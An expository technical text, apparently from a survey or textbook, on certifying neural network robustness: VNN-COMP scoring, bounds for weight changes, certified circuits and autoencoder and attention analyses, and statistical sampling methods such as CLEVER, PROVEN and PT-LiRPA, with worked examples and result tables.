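Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and seven tools appear in its final ranking (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 there were 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

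Each benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a property to check and a time limit. The time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each or six of one hour each. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost. The networks range from small aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with 300 hidden units to large image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters. Many of the properties concern robustness around an image, while others set safety limits on a controller's output.

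α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN with β-CROWN's branching, adds further constraints to tighten the bounds, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Backward linear bounds with a dual norm at the end thus remain at the core of the leading verifier, although it relies on branching to settle cases that a single relaxation cannot. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and Vibecheck in 2026, with PyRAT third both times.

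A tool's score on each benchmark is its points as a percentage of the most points any tool earned there, so the ranking does not directly measure how many instances a tool can settle. A tool can score 100 even if most instances remain unsolved. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so a tool earns nothing for those it does not enter. CORA finished fourth in 2025 after entering only nine benchmarks.

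A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unanswered instance earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. One error cancels 15 correct answers, which discourages guessing. The organisers can apply the penalty only if they know an answer is wrong, and they usually have no independent solution. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. If every tool wrongly certifies the same property, comparing their answers does not reveal the error.

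Until 2025, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could both count as correct, because one tool might prove the original property while another found a violation just outside the permitted inputs. In 2026, the input had to meet the limits exactly. If the network's output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result could not count against another tool's proof. Such cases arise because computers round numbers, and rounding can also affect the certificates.

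The competition accepts different kinds of evidence from different tools. In 2025, the NNV tool included a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, as Kaulen and colleagues note in describing it. A "holds" verdict from that method is a weaker claim than a certificate from a sound verifier, but both earn 10 points if no one finds a counterexample.

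## Experiments with disturbances inside a network

The attacks and certificates compared so far deal only with changes to a network's input. Its weights can also change, for instance when engineers round them to save memory, and researchers overwrite the outputs of hidden units to study how a network works. Bounds for both kinds of disturbance follow from the calculations for input changes.

### Changes to the weights

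Suppose a layer with weight matrix W receives the undisturbed vector h. If W becomes W + ΔW, the layer's pre-activations shift by ΔW·h. Because h is fixed, this shift is linear in ΔW, with the entries of h as coefficients. If no weight changes by more than ε, each pre-activation moves by at most ε‖h‖₁.

The vector g holds the margin's coefficients for these pre-activations. If all units from this layer onwards are stable, the margin is m + g·(ΔW·h). The weight in row j and column k has the coefficient gⱼhₖ. The absolute values of these coefficients sum to ‖g‖₁‖h‖₁, so the lowest margin is m − ε‖g‖₁‖h‖₁.

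In the example network at the input (2, 1), the first layer has h = (2, 1) and g = (1, −1), with ℓ1 norms 3 and 2. The pre-activations, 3 and 1, change by at most 3ε, so neither unit can switch off before ε = 1/3. The margin is at least 2 − 6ε, which also reaches zero at ε = 1/3. The radius of 1/3 is exact because changing the weights from 1, 1, 1 and −1 to 2/3, 2/3, 4/3 and −2/3 makes both scores 2. If only the output layer's weights change, the disturbance enters after the last ReLU, where h = (3, 1). The lowest margin is then 2 − 8ε, and the exact radius is 1/4.

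When the weights of two layers change, the later layer receives h + Δh, where Δh depends on the earlier change. Its pre-activations then contain the term ΔW·Δh, a product of two unknowns, and the dual norm applies only to linear functions. A program can enclose such a product between linear functions, much as it encloses an unstable ReLU. If p ≥ a and q ≥ b, then (p − a)(q − b) ≥ 0, and therefore

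pq ≥ bp + aq − ab.

For two weights p and q between 0.9 and 1.1, this gives pq ≥ 0.9p + 0.9q − 0.81. The bound is exact when either weight is 0.9 and is 0.04 too low when both are 1.1.

In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) turn this into a general procedure. They represent a network as a graph of operations, with the weights as additional inputs. To handle networks with branches, the backward calculation processes each operation only after all the later operations that use its result, and adds up the coefficients from them. They prove that the final bounds hold for every permitted combination of inputs and weights.

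One illustration by Xu and colleagues has ten input coordinates and four matrices with 375 weights in total, and the output bound is linear in all 385 numbers. The dual norm gives the worst case if one norm limits the combined change, while the worst cases of the separate parts are added if each matrix has its own limit. Xu and colleagues also used the method to create a network with a provably flat loss around its learned weights.

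The last step can also handle changes that no norm describes. In a sentiment classification task, Xu and colleagues allow up to six words in a sentence to change to listed synonyms. The network first turns each word into an embedding vector, so each synonym adds a fixed amount to the linear bound. A program goes through the sentence word by word and records the lowest value the bound can reach with each number of replacements.

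They tested this on a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. After ordinary training, it classified 82.0 per cent of unchanged test sentences correctly. Linear bounds certified 38.7 per cent against six replacements, and interval arithmetic certified 0.6 per cent. A transformer with certified training classified 78.5 per cent of unchanged sentences correctly, and 77.1 per cent with a certificate.

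### Circuits that agree with the full network

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the parts responsible for it. A circuit is a subset of the network's units or filters that they believe produces some behaviour. To test a circuit, they fix the outputs of all other parts, often at zero or an average value, and check that the network's output stays nearly the same. This test covers only the inputs and fixed values they tried.

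Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two guarantees that cover continuous ranges:

- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a set of norm balls, with the removed parts held at fixed values.
- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on given inputs stays within the tolerance when the removed parts take any values that some input in a continuous range can produce together.

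To check either guarantee, the program joins a copy of the circuit to the full network and bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching, the full network processes an input from the permitted range and passes the values of the removed parts to the copy. With ReLU units, the joined network is still piecewise linear. Hadad and colleagues analyze it with the verifier α,β-CROWN, whose linear bounds use the dual norm.

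They tested small vision networks from the verification literature. Their circuits consisted of single units for digits and convolutional filters for the other data sets. Each search started with the full network and removed parts one at a time as long as the circuit still passed its test. The table shows the percentage of circuits found by ordinary tests that were robust over the whole continuous range. The first percentage column is for input robustness, and the next two are for patching robustness.

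| Data set | Tested on sampled inputs | Removed parts set to zero | Removed parts set to averages | Time for a certified search (input, patching) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% | 10 min, 12 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% | 50 min, 90 min |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 17 min, 48 min |
| Taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 min, 3 min |

The ordinary searches took less than a second on average. The certified search accepts a removal only with a proof, so all its circuits were robust by design. Requiring proof did not make the circuits much larger. For digits, the input-robust circuits had 15.8 units on average, compared with 12.6 for those found by sampling, and the patching-robust circuits had 17.0, compared with 20.0 for those found by setting removed parts to zero.

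A procedure that removes parts one at a time can stop too early. Suppose a circuit adds three parts modulo 2, with the values x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the full network's output is x₂. Removing any one part changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the test requires both guarantees, the range for the removed parts includes the range for the inputs, and any values that different parts can reach separately can also be reached together.

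### Replacement networks for language models

A unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a replacement network to imitate one part of the model. The replacement has a wide hidden layer whose units are called features, and only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's internal state at one layer, and a transcoder reproduces the output of a layer's feed-forward part. An automatic procedure labels each feature by the text that activates it. These labels describe the language model only as far as the replacement matches it, and most evaluations measure the match on unaltered text.

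Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine the effect of paraphrasing the text. For each sentence, they record the model's internal state at one word under several paraphrases and take the smallest box that contains these states. They then attack the replacement network by searching the box for a state that changes the network's 20 most active features.

In the autoencoder of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, the attack lowered the average overlap to about 11 of the 20 features for boxes made by replacing one word with a synonym, and to about five for boxes made by rewriting whole sentences. The attack also reduced the overlap in the replacements for four other models with one to three billion parameters. These numbers may exaggerate the effect of real paraphrases, because the attack can use any state in the box, including states that no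 sentence produces.

To certify a bound on the mismatch, Ladner and Althoff subtract the replacement's output from that of the part it imitates and look for a δ that no coordinate of the difference exceeds anywhere in the box. They represent the possible differences as a zonotope, so the dual-norm step again takes the ℓ1 norm of the noise coefficients.

The autoencoder's hidden layer has 24,576 features, while GPT-2's internal state has 768 coordinates. A full zonotope for the hidden layer would be very large. Because the layer lies between two linear maps, the program can instead enclose each feature in a band and multiply the two weight matrices, with the slopes of the bands between them, into a single 768 × 768 matrix. This reduces time and memory by a factor of about 32. The median check took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

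At layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified upper bound on the autoencoder's mismatch was typically below 1. The bound grew in later layers, but so did the largest mismatch found by attacks, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the growth. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median mismatch found by attacks was 0.055 for one-word changes, and the median certified bound was 0.225. For rewritten sentences, the values were 0.187 and 1.935, so the true maximum could lie anywhere in a tenfold range.

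Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the certified set. This reduced the certified mismatch by about 90 per cent, but its median was still around 50, even though the median paraphrase box extended only 0.69 from its centre. In a separate test with boxes of radius 0.01, retraining raised the median from 11 to 30. Retraining therefore helps with larger disturbances but reduces accuracy on smaller ones. Only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changes its prediction of the next word or word fragment for 21 per cent of one-word paraphrases.

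Some of these networks are not piecewise linear in the usual sense. GPT-2's feed-forward part uses a smooth activation function, which the program also encloses in a band. The replacements for Google's Gemma models use JumpReLU, which outputs 0 for inputs up to a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. The band must cover the jump at the threshold, so the bounds are looser.

Each certificate covers one layer and one box built from sampled paraphrases, so another paraphrase may produce a state outside the box. A proof for the whole model would require each layer's box to contain everything the previous layer can output, and the boxes at layer 6 of GPT-2 are about five times too small. The program would also have to carry the disturbance through the attention layers.

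### Why softmax and layer normalisation need extra bounds

Attention compares the words of a text by computing scores. Each score is the inner product of two vectors, one for each word in the pair. If the disturbance affects both vectors, the score contains products of unknowns. Softmax then turns the scores a₁, …, aₛ for one word into positive weights that sum to 1:

sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₛ)).

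Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. It then rescales and shifts the results by learned amounts.

The stability test does not apply to the exponential function or layer normalisation. A ReLU has two linear pieces, but the exponential function is curved everywhere, and layer normalisation divides by a quantity that changes with its input. Neither is affine on a whole region, so the coefficients of δ change even for tiny disturbances.

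A program can bound each curved operation between two linear functions. For the exponential, a tangent gives a lower bound, and the straight line joining the curve's end points over the input range gives an upper bound. The inequality above for weights can also bound products. The backward calculation and the dual norm then work as before, but every bounded operation adds error. Two algebraic facts about these operations can reduce this error.

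First, the attention weights sum to 1. Suppose three weights have the ranges 0.45 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5, and 0.15 to 0.3. Taken separately, these ranges allow the second weight to exceed the first, with 0.5 against 0.45. But the third weight would then be 0.05, which is below its range. The second weight can be at most 0.4, when the first and third are at their minimums, so the first is always the largest.

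The second fact limits normalised coordinates. Let z₁, …, z_d be the coordinates after the division by the standard deviation. Their sum is 0 and their squares sum to d. The coordinates other than zₖ sum to −zₖ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

zₖ² ≤ (d − 1)(d − zₖ²), and hence |zₖ| ≤ √(d − 1).

For GPT-2, the limit is about 27.7 however large the disturbance is, so layer normalisation stops the bounds from growing indefinitely with depth. Implementations add a small constant before dividing, which can only make the coordinates smaller.

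### Attention patterns over a neighbourhood

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that developed CROWN) uses both facts to certify three statements about attention: the most-attended words stay the same, the total weight on chosen words stays above a threshold, and the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely attention is spread, stays within a range.

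They represent the possible values with constrained polynomial zonotopes. These allow products of the noise variables and equations between them, so inner products need no linear enclosure. To prove that one word always receives the most attention, the program need not bound the softmax, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. It only has to show that every other score minus the leading one stays negative. If no normalisation comes first, this difference is a quadratic polynomial in the disturbance at the first layer. The program bounds each type of term separately. For example, with α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1, take

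−1 + 0.3α₁ − 0.2α₂ − 0.4α₁² + 0.3α₁α₂.

The linear terms add at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the dual norm of their coefficients. The square adds at most 0 and the product at most 0.3. The total is at most −0.2, which proves the statement. For GPT-2, normalisation comes before the scores, and the program adds another error term.

An earlier analysis of GPT-2 had identified two attention heads, 0.1 and 0.10, as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name and let every coordinate of every embedding change by up to ε. On the undisturbed sentences, head 0.10 showed the expected pattern in all 60 cases and head 0.1 in 36. At ε = 0.0005, the program certified all 60 cases for head 0.10 but only one for head 0.1. At ε = 0.001, it certified 95 per cent of cases for head 0.10 and none for head 0.1. At ε = 0.002, it certified none for either head.

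A missing certificate does not prove that head 0.1 is unstable. But in a broader test of GPT-2's first layer at ε = 0.001, the certificates covered 70.2 per cent of cases and attacks failed in 72.7 per cent, so loose bounds probably explain little of the difference. However, the disturbances, with ε from 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest replacement word.

A stable attention pattern is not always useful. In a model with 1,218 parameters and two heads per layer, both heads looked equally dispensable when Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The gradient criterion favoured removing head 0, but the certificates showed that head 1's attention was stable, hardly responding to the input. They removed head 1 because they also knew that the task was to find a repeated item. Across 20 training runs, choosing by certificates gave an average accuracy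 of 84.5 per cent under attack, compared with 78.5 per cent for choosing by gradients.

Beyond the first layer, the method approximates all earlier computation by its gradient at the undisturbed input. It then needs a bound on how much the gradient can change within the ball. The next table compares the method's reported results with those of attacks and two older methods. Each entry is the percentage of cases in which a method reports that the most-attended word stays the same or, for attacks, in which they fail to change it.

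| Model and layer | ε | Zhang and colleagues | Attacks fail | CROWN | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 51.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 | 0.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 90.9 | 0.8 | 10.7 |

The figures in the new method's column rest on an estimate, so they are not certificates in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues measure the gradient's change at 30 sampled points and enlarge the result by a safety factor. The change may be larger between the samples, a weakness Goodfellow also found in CLEVER. Zhang and colleagues call the results sound because a provable bound also exists. But the existence of that bound does not make the estimate valid, and on a small synthetic model the bound was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. Their attacks found no counterexample in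 450 combinations of input and ε, which supports the estimate but does not prove it.

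## Random sampling of perturbations

To test a decision by random sampling, a tester draws perturbations at random, runs the network on each and counts how often the decision changes. If it never changes, this limits the probability of a failure under the distribution sampled, but proves nothing about the worst case. A sample of 30 points also cannot show how much a gradient changes over a whole ball.

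### What N draws without a failure prove

Let p be the probability that a random perturbation changes the decision. The probability that N independent draws all leave the decision unchanged is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent, when p = 3/N. A tester who sees no failure in N draws can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/N. For N = 10,000, this limit is 0.0003.

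The 95 per cent confidence level describes the procedure. If p is 3/N or more, the test has at most a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. For 99.999 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 11.5. The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of input coordinates.

The tester must fix N in advance and count every draw, because anyone who starts again after each failure will eventually get a clean run. If exactly one draw fails, the limit on p rises to about 4.7/N, and that draw proves the decision is unstable. The limit applies only to the input that the tester perturbed. Drawing one perturbation around each of 10,000 random test images would give a limit on the average failure probability over all images, but single images could still fail far more often.

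At the input (2, 1), the example network has a true radius of 1, so a box with ε = 1.05 extends just beyond it. The perturbed x₂ ranges from −0.05 to 2.05. The decision changes when x₂ is negative, because both units are then on and the margin is 2x₂. This strip fills 0.05/2.1 = 1/42 of the box. A hundred uniform draws all miss it with probability (41/42)¹⁰⁰, about 9 per cent. A tester whose draws all missed would report that p is below 3 per cent, which is true because 1/42 is about 2.4 per cent. But the decision is not stable in the box, as one step of the sign attack shows.

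### Why random noise misses the worst case on images

With two inputs, the failing strip is large enough for a few hundred draws to hit it, but with 784 pixels, a failing set can exist that no feasible number of draws will hit.

For the earlier linear margin, whose 784 coefficients all equal 0.01, the worst perturbation with ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞ lowers the margin by 0.784. If each δᵢ is drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, its variance is ε²/3. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the change in the margin is 0.01 × 0.1 × √(784/3), about 0.016. The worst drop is √(3 × 784), or about 48, standard deviations.

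Suppose that the undisturbed margin is 0.392, half the worst drop. The exact certified radius is 0.05, so at ε = 0.1 many perturbations change the decision. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often random draws find one. If independent terms lie in intervals of widths w₁, w₂, …, their sum falls t or more below its mean with probability at most

exp(−2t² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)).

Here t = 0.392 and each width is 0.002, so the exponent is −98. The chance that a random draw changes the decision is below 3 in 10⁴³.

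A random perturbation moves about half the pixels in the harmful direction and half in the harmless one, so their effects mostly cancel. The chance that all 784 pixels move in the harmful direction is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁻²³⁶.

For the ℓ∞ ball, the gap depends on how the margin's weight is spread over the pixels. If the margin has coefficients c, the worst drop is √3‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂ times the standard deviation of the random drop. If only one pixel had a nonzero coefficient, this ratio would be about 1.7, and a quarter of the draws would change the decision when the margin is half the worst drop. For uniform draws from an ℓ2 ball in 784 dimensions, the ratio is about 28 for any coefficients.

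This margin also has two very different radii, although neither calculation is loose. No perturbation up to ε = 0.05 changes the decision. Under uniform noise, the normal approximation gives a failure probability of one in a thousand at about ε = 0.78, roughly 16 times the first radius.

### Estimating very rare failures

To support the claim that p is below 10⁻¹², a tester would need three trillion clean draws. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such probabilities with multilevel splitting, an established technique for simulating rare events. It writes a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones:

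1. The program draws, say, 1,000 perturbations and finds the margin that separates the lowest tenth from the rest.
2. It discards the other nine tenths and copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. It moves each copy by small random steps and rejects any step that lifts the margin back above the threshold. The copies spread out over the part of the ball with low margins.
4. It sets a new, lower threshold at the lowest tenth of the moved copies, and repeats until the threshold reaches zero.

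Each level contributes a factor of 1/10, so twelve levels reach 10⁻¹². The 784-pixel margin would take at least 43.

The result is an estimate without a limit like 3/N. Anderson and Sojoudi criticise the method for this lack of a formal guarantee in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*. The steps also depend on the margin falling gradually towards the failing set. If a small pocket of failures is surrounded by high margins, the copies may settle elsewhere and never enter it.

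An engineer with an accurate estimate of 10⁻⁴³ would know that uniform noise will never cause this failure in practice, but an adversary who can compute a gradient causes it on the first try.

### Estimating the radius from sampled gradients

CLEVER uses random points to estimate a worst case, the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient in a ball of radius R. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee divides the margin by this norm, which is difficult to find. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CLEVER, uses one-sided derivatives to extend the guarantee to ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps at the edges of linear regions.

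The program draws batches of random points from the ball and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. According to extreme value theory, if the norms have a finite upper limit, the maxima of large batches often follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end point. The program fits this distribution to the recorded maxima, takes its end point as the largest gradient norm in the ball, and divides the margin by it.

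In the example network, the margin's gradient has ℓ1 norm 2 wherever at least one unit is on. A largest norm of 2 gives a score of 2/2 = 1, which is the exact radius. The method goes wrong if the steep part of the function is small. If none of 20,000 sampled gradients is steep, the 3/N rule shows only that steep regions fill less than about 0.015 per cent of the ball. The fitted curve extrapolates beyond the largest sampled norm, but gradients from flat regions contain no information about a narrow ramp elsewhere.

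Goodfellow, whose staircase function exploits this weakness, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He adds that the problem can also arise without an artificial staircase. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of bits, so every function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps, and a function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant. A sigmoid unit, which levels off for large inputs, can become so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER then reports a high score without a warning, and the user cannot distinguish it from an accurate high score.

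Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they intend the score for a network's designers, who know whether the network contains a rounding step. If it does, the designers can compute gradients as if that step passed its input through unchanged, a technique from the literature on attacks. Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER computes gradients by backpropagation rather than from small differences between outputs, where rounding does more damage.

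They tested the remedy on a 121-layer image classifier, using 100 ImageNet images and 204,800 sampled gradients for each score. One version of the network first reduced each colour channel of the input image from 8 bits to 3, and another first compressed the image as a JPEG. The table gives average ℓ2 scores for three choices of rival class, beside the average size of the perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner attack found.

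| Rival class | CLEVER, plain network | CLEVER, fewer bits | CLEVER, JPEG | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The rounding steps no longer inflate the score. Weng and colleagues conclude that this resolves Goodfellow's concerns, but it handles only a masking step that the designer knows about, and Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knows the cause of masking could remove it. The sampling still misses a steep, narrow part of the function that training has produced in the ordinary weights. The substituted gradients are also those of a different function, so even their exact maximum would not give a proven radius for the rounded network.

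The scores are all smaller than the attack's perturbations, but the sizes of those perturbations are only upper bounds on the true radius, so the comparison does not prove that any score is a lower bound.

The reply also proposes a second-order score for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses b, the dual norm of the gradient at the input, and a, an estimate of the largest curvature in the ball. For a margin m, the radius is (−b + √(b² + 2am))/a, capped at R. On a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, the average scores of the two versions were close, for example 0.024 and 0.026 against the runner-up class, where the attack needed 0.101. The formula does not suit ReLU networks, because the curvature is zero inside every linear region. As a tends to zero, the formula becomes m/b, which is the distance d_D and does not account for units switching.

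### Linear bounds under random noise

The linear bounds behind a certificate can also limit the probability of a random failure. *PROVEN* (2018) presents a method of the same name that builds on Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert, a certifier for convolutional networks. The method first computes a linear function k + g·δ that never exceeds the margin in the ball. A certificate would use the minimum of this function over the ball, k − ε‖g‖∗. PROVEN instead bounds the probability that the function is negative under the stated noise. Wherever the function is positive, the margin is positive too, so this probability is an upper limit on p.

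For the example network at ε = 1.05, the relaxation gives

margin ≥ 1.45 + 0.262δ₁ + 1.738δ₂.

The lowest value is −0.65, so there is no certificate, which is correct because some perturbations do change the decision. The right-hand side is negative on 10.3 per cent of the box, so under uniform noise at most that share of perturbations changes the decision. The true share is 2.4 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the line that bounds the second ReLU from above.

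With many inputs, the exact share is hard to compute, but a concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's can bound it. In this example the bound is only 73 per cent, because two terms can't cancel much. The bound becomes strong when many pixels contribute.

Unlike the 3/N rule, this calculation uses no samples and its result has no confidence level, because the limit on p follows from the weights and the noise distribution. However, it requires access to the weights, and the noise has to be Gaussian or have independent coordinates.

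Anderson and Sojoudi leave out the linear bound and sample the network directly. They draw N perturbed inputs and compute the lowest margin among them. If it is not negative, they state that the failure probability is at most some chosen p, with confidence 1 − β. Their theorem, which comes from a technique in control engineering, requires

N ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/β) + 1).

For p = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁵, the theorem requires 25,026 draws. This is conservative, since the argument behind the 3/N rule needs only 11,508 for the same claim. To find the largest radius that passes, the program repeats the test at different radii with fresh draws. The error probabilities of these tests can add up, but with β = 10⁻⁵ the total for twenty tests is at most 0.0002.

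They compared the radii with PROVEN's on digit classifiers, averaging over ten images, each with a random rival class. The noise was uniform in an ℓ∞ ball, and the permitted failure probability was 0.001. The worst-case column gives CROWN's certified radii for the same networks.

| Layers × units per layer | CROWN, worst case | PROVEN | Direct sampling | Sampling ÷ PROVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20, ReLU | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.350 | 7 |
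| 3 × 20, ReLU | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.351 | 9 |
| 2 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.607 | 11 |
| 3 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.645 | 18 |
| 4 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0096 | 0.013 | 0.569 | 44 |
| 4 × 1,024, tanh | 0.0068 | 0.0075 | 0.473 | 64 |

The paper describes the gain as nearly 50 times, though its result for the deepest tanh network is higher. PROVEN's radius is only 9 to 77 per cent above the worst-case radius in these rows, because its linear function must lie below the margin throughout the ball. As the ball grows, more units become unstable and the function drops quickly.

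A second experiment supports this explanation. Anderson and Sojoudi repeated the comparison on purely linear classifiers, where the linear bound is exact, and direct sampling gave radii only 1.6 to 1.7 times PROVEN's at the same failure probability.

Direct sampling was slower than PROVEN at a failure probability of 0.001, taking 535 seconds on the four-layer ReLU network compared with 67. At 0.25, the theorem requires only 101 draws, and sampling took 1.5 seconds while PROVEN took 55. The radii at 0.25 are very conservative. Of more than 48,000 new draws per network, no more than 0.3 per cent failed, because 101 draws in a row are unlikely to pass without a failure unless failures are already rare.

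The comparison with PROVEN is fair because both methods bound the same probability, but a comparison with CROWN would not be, because CROWN's guarantee covers every perturbation in the ball. If pixel intensities run from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the same uniformly grey image, so two digits of different classes cannot both have stable decisions at that radius on any network. The sampled radii of 0.57 to 0.65 on the larger ReLU networks are possible only because uniform noise almost never turns a digit grey. Weng and colleagues measured an average exact radius of 0.078 on a network of the same size as the smallest one, though on different images. This is less than a quarter of the 0.350 for random noise.

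### Sampled ranges inside a certificate

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes PT-LiRPA, which uses random inputs to find the range of each hidden unit and then runs the usual backward calculation with these ranges. The last step still uses the dual norm to compute the worst case over the whole ball.

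A sampled range runs from the lowest to the highest value in the sample, so it is never wider than the true range and is usually narrower. A narrower range raises the bound on the margin, but it can produce a false certificate because it misses some values.

Sampling can produce a false certificate for the one-input network with margin 1 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.2). At x = 0 its true radius is 0.3, so at ε = 0.305 some perturbations change the decision. Suppose the program draws 100 inputs and none exceeds about 0.299. The sampled range of the unit then ends near 0.099 instead of 0.105, so the lower bound on the margin is just above zero and the program wrongly certifies the decision. This happens about 37 per cent of the time. With 10,000 draws it would practically never happen in this network.

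Marzari and colleagues give two guarantees. One uses Samuel Wilks's result on tolerance limits: with probability 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of all further draws fall within the range of the first n. At 95 per cent confidence this is the 3/N rule again, with values outside the range counted as failures. Strictly, the formula applies to one end of the range, and for both ends together the 3 becomes 4.7. After an adjustment for the number of units, the linear bound holds with high probability on a fraction R of the ball, but the guarantee does not cover the rest, where an adversary would look.

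The other guarantee is meant to cover the whole ball. It widens each range by a correction from extreme value theory, which CLEVER also uses. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest values in the sample, the program lowers the bottom of the range by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)⁻ᵃ − 1).

Here p is the allowed probability of error at that end, and the program estimates a from the spacing of the other low values. It handles the top of the range the same way. For m units, all the ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

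The correction assumes that the values thin out regularly towards the end of the range, and that the sample reaches far enough to show this. Both assumptions can hold when there are few inputs, but the dimension calculation gives reason to doubt them when there are many. For a first-layer unit with 784 equal coefficients, the highest of 350,000 draws lies about 4.6 standard deviations from the centre, while the true end of the range is about 48 away. In tests on digit classifiers with 350,000 draws, the corrections averaged about 8 per cent of the lowest sampled value, which is far too little to close such a gap.

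Marzari and colleagues illustrate the benefit and risk of sampling with a small network that has two inputs and two hidden layers of two units. An exact solver finds that its output ranges from −33.0 to 18.89. CROWN gives a lower bound of −42. Sampled ranges raise this bound to −34.4, or −34.9 with the correction, and both are valid. But applying the correction directly to the sampled outputs gives an upper limit of 18.83, slightly below the true maximum. The researchers therefore argue for keeping the linear bounds, whose looseness can absorb small errors in the sampled ranges.

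In their main comparison, they averaged certified radii over ten images per network, using 350,000 draws and a stated confidence of at least 99 per cent. On a three-layer digit classifier with ReLUs, the average radius was 0.031 with CROWN, 0.035 with PROVEN and 0.067 with PT-LiRPA. The largest gain was on a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, from 0.0024 with CROWN to 0.0087 with PT-LiRPA. Sampling the ranges added less than a second to each network's total time. With newer relaxations such as α-CROWN, the gain on a two-layer digit network was still at least a factor of 1.5.

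Direct evidence on soundness is limited. For one perturbed image and a two-layer digit classifier, the PT-LiRPA bounds contained the exact range of all ten outputs and were tighter than the α-CROWN bounds. For example, the first output lies between −17.26 and −15.49, and PT-LiRPA gave −17.44 to −15.38. Marzari and colleagues report similar results on their other networks. The ranges were therefore good enough in these cases, but a PT-LiRPA result is still a statistical claim, and an error in one hidden range can affect every later layer.

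### Certificates and random draws on the same classifier

Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both certificates and uniform sampling in *Bern2Edge*. Their system turns a neural network into a short list of rules for small, low-power chips. A rule assigns a class when certain weighted sums of the inputs lie between set limits. If several rules apply, the system uses the one that was most accurate on the training data.

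The rules were tested on gamma-ray telescope data with ten input features. The noise could move each feature by up to c times its standard deviation in the training data, so the possible inputs form a box. To certify a decision, the program computes the exact range of each weighted sum over this box, which is the dual-norm calculation for ℓ∞ with a separate limit for each feature. An earlier step rescales each feature, but it preserves order, so the box remains a box. The decision is stable if no rule of equal or higher accuracy for another class can apply anywhere in the box.

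The test used 2,485 points that the rules covered and classified correctly. Each noise level had 20 uniform draws around each point, or about 50,000 draws. The last column gives the share of points certified by interval arithmetic for a ReLU network trained on the same data.

| Noise level c | Random draws classified correctly | Points certified, rules | Points certified, ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
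| 0.01 | 99.6% | 83.4% | 80.1% |
| 0.03 | 99.0% | 59.4% | 27.1% |
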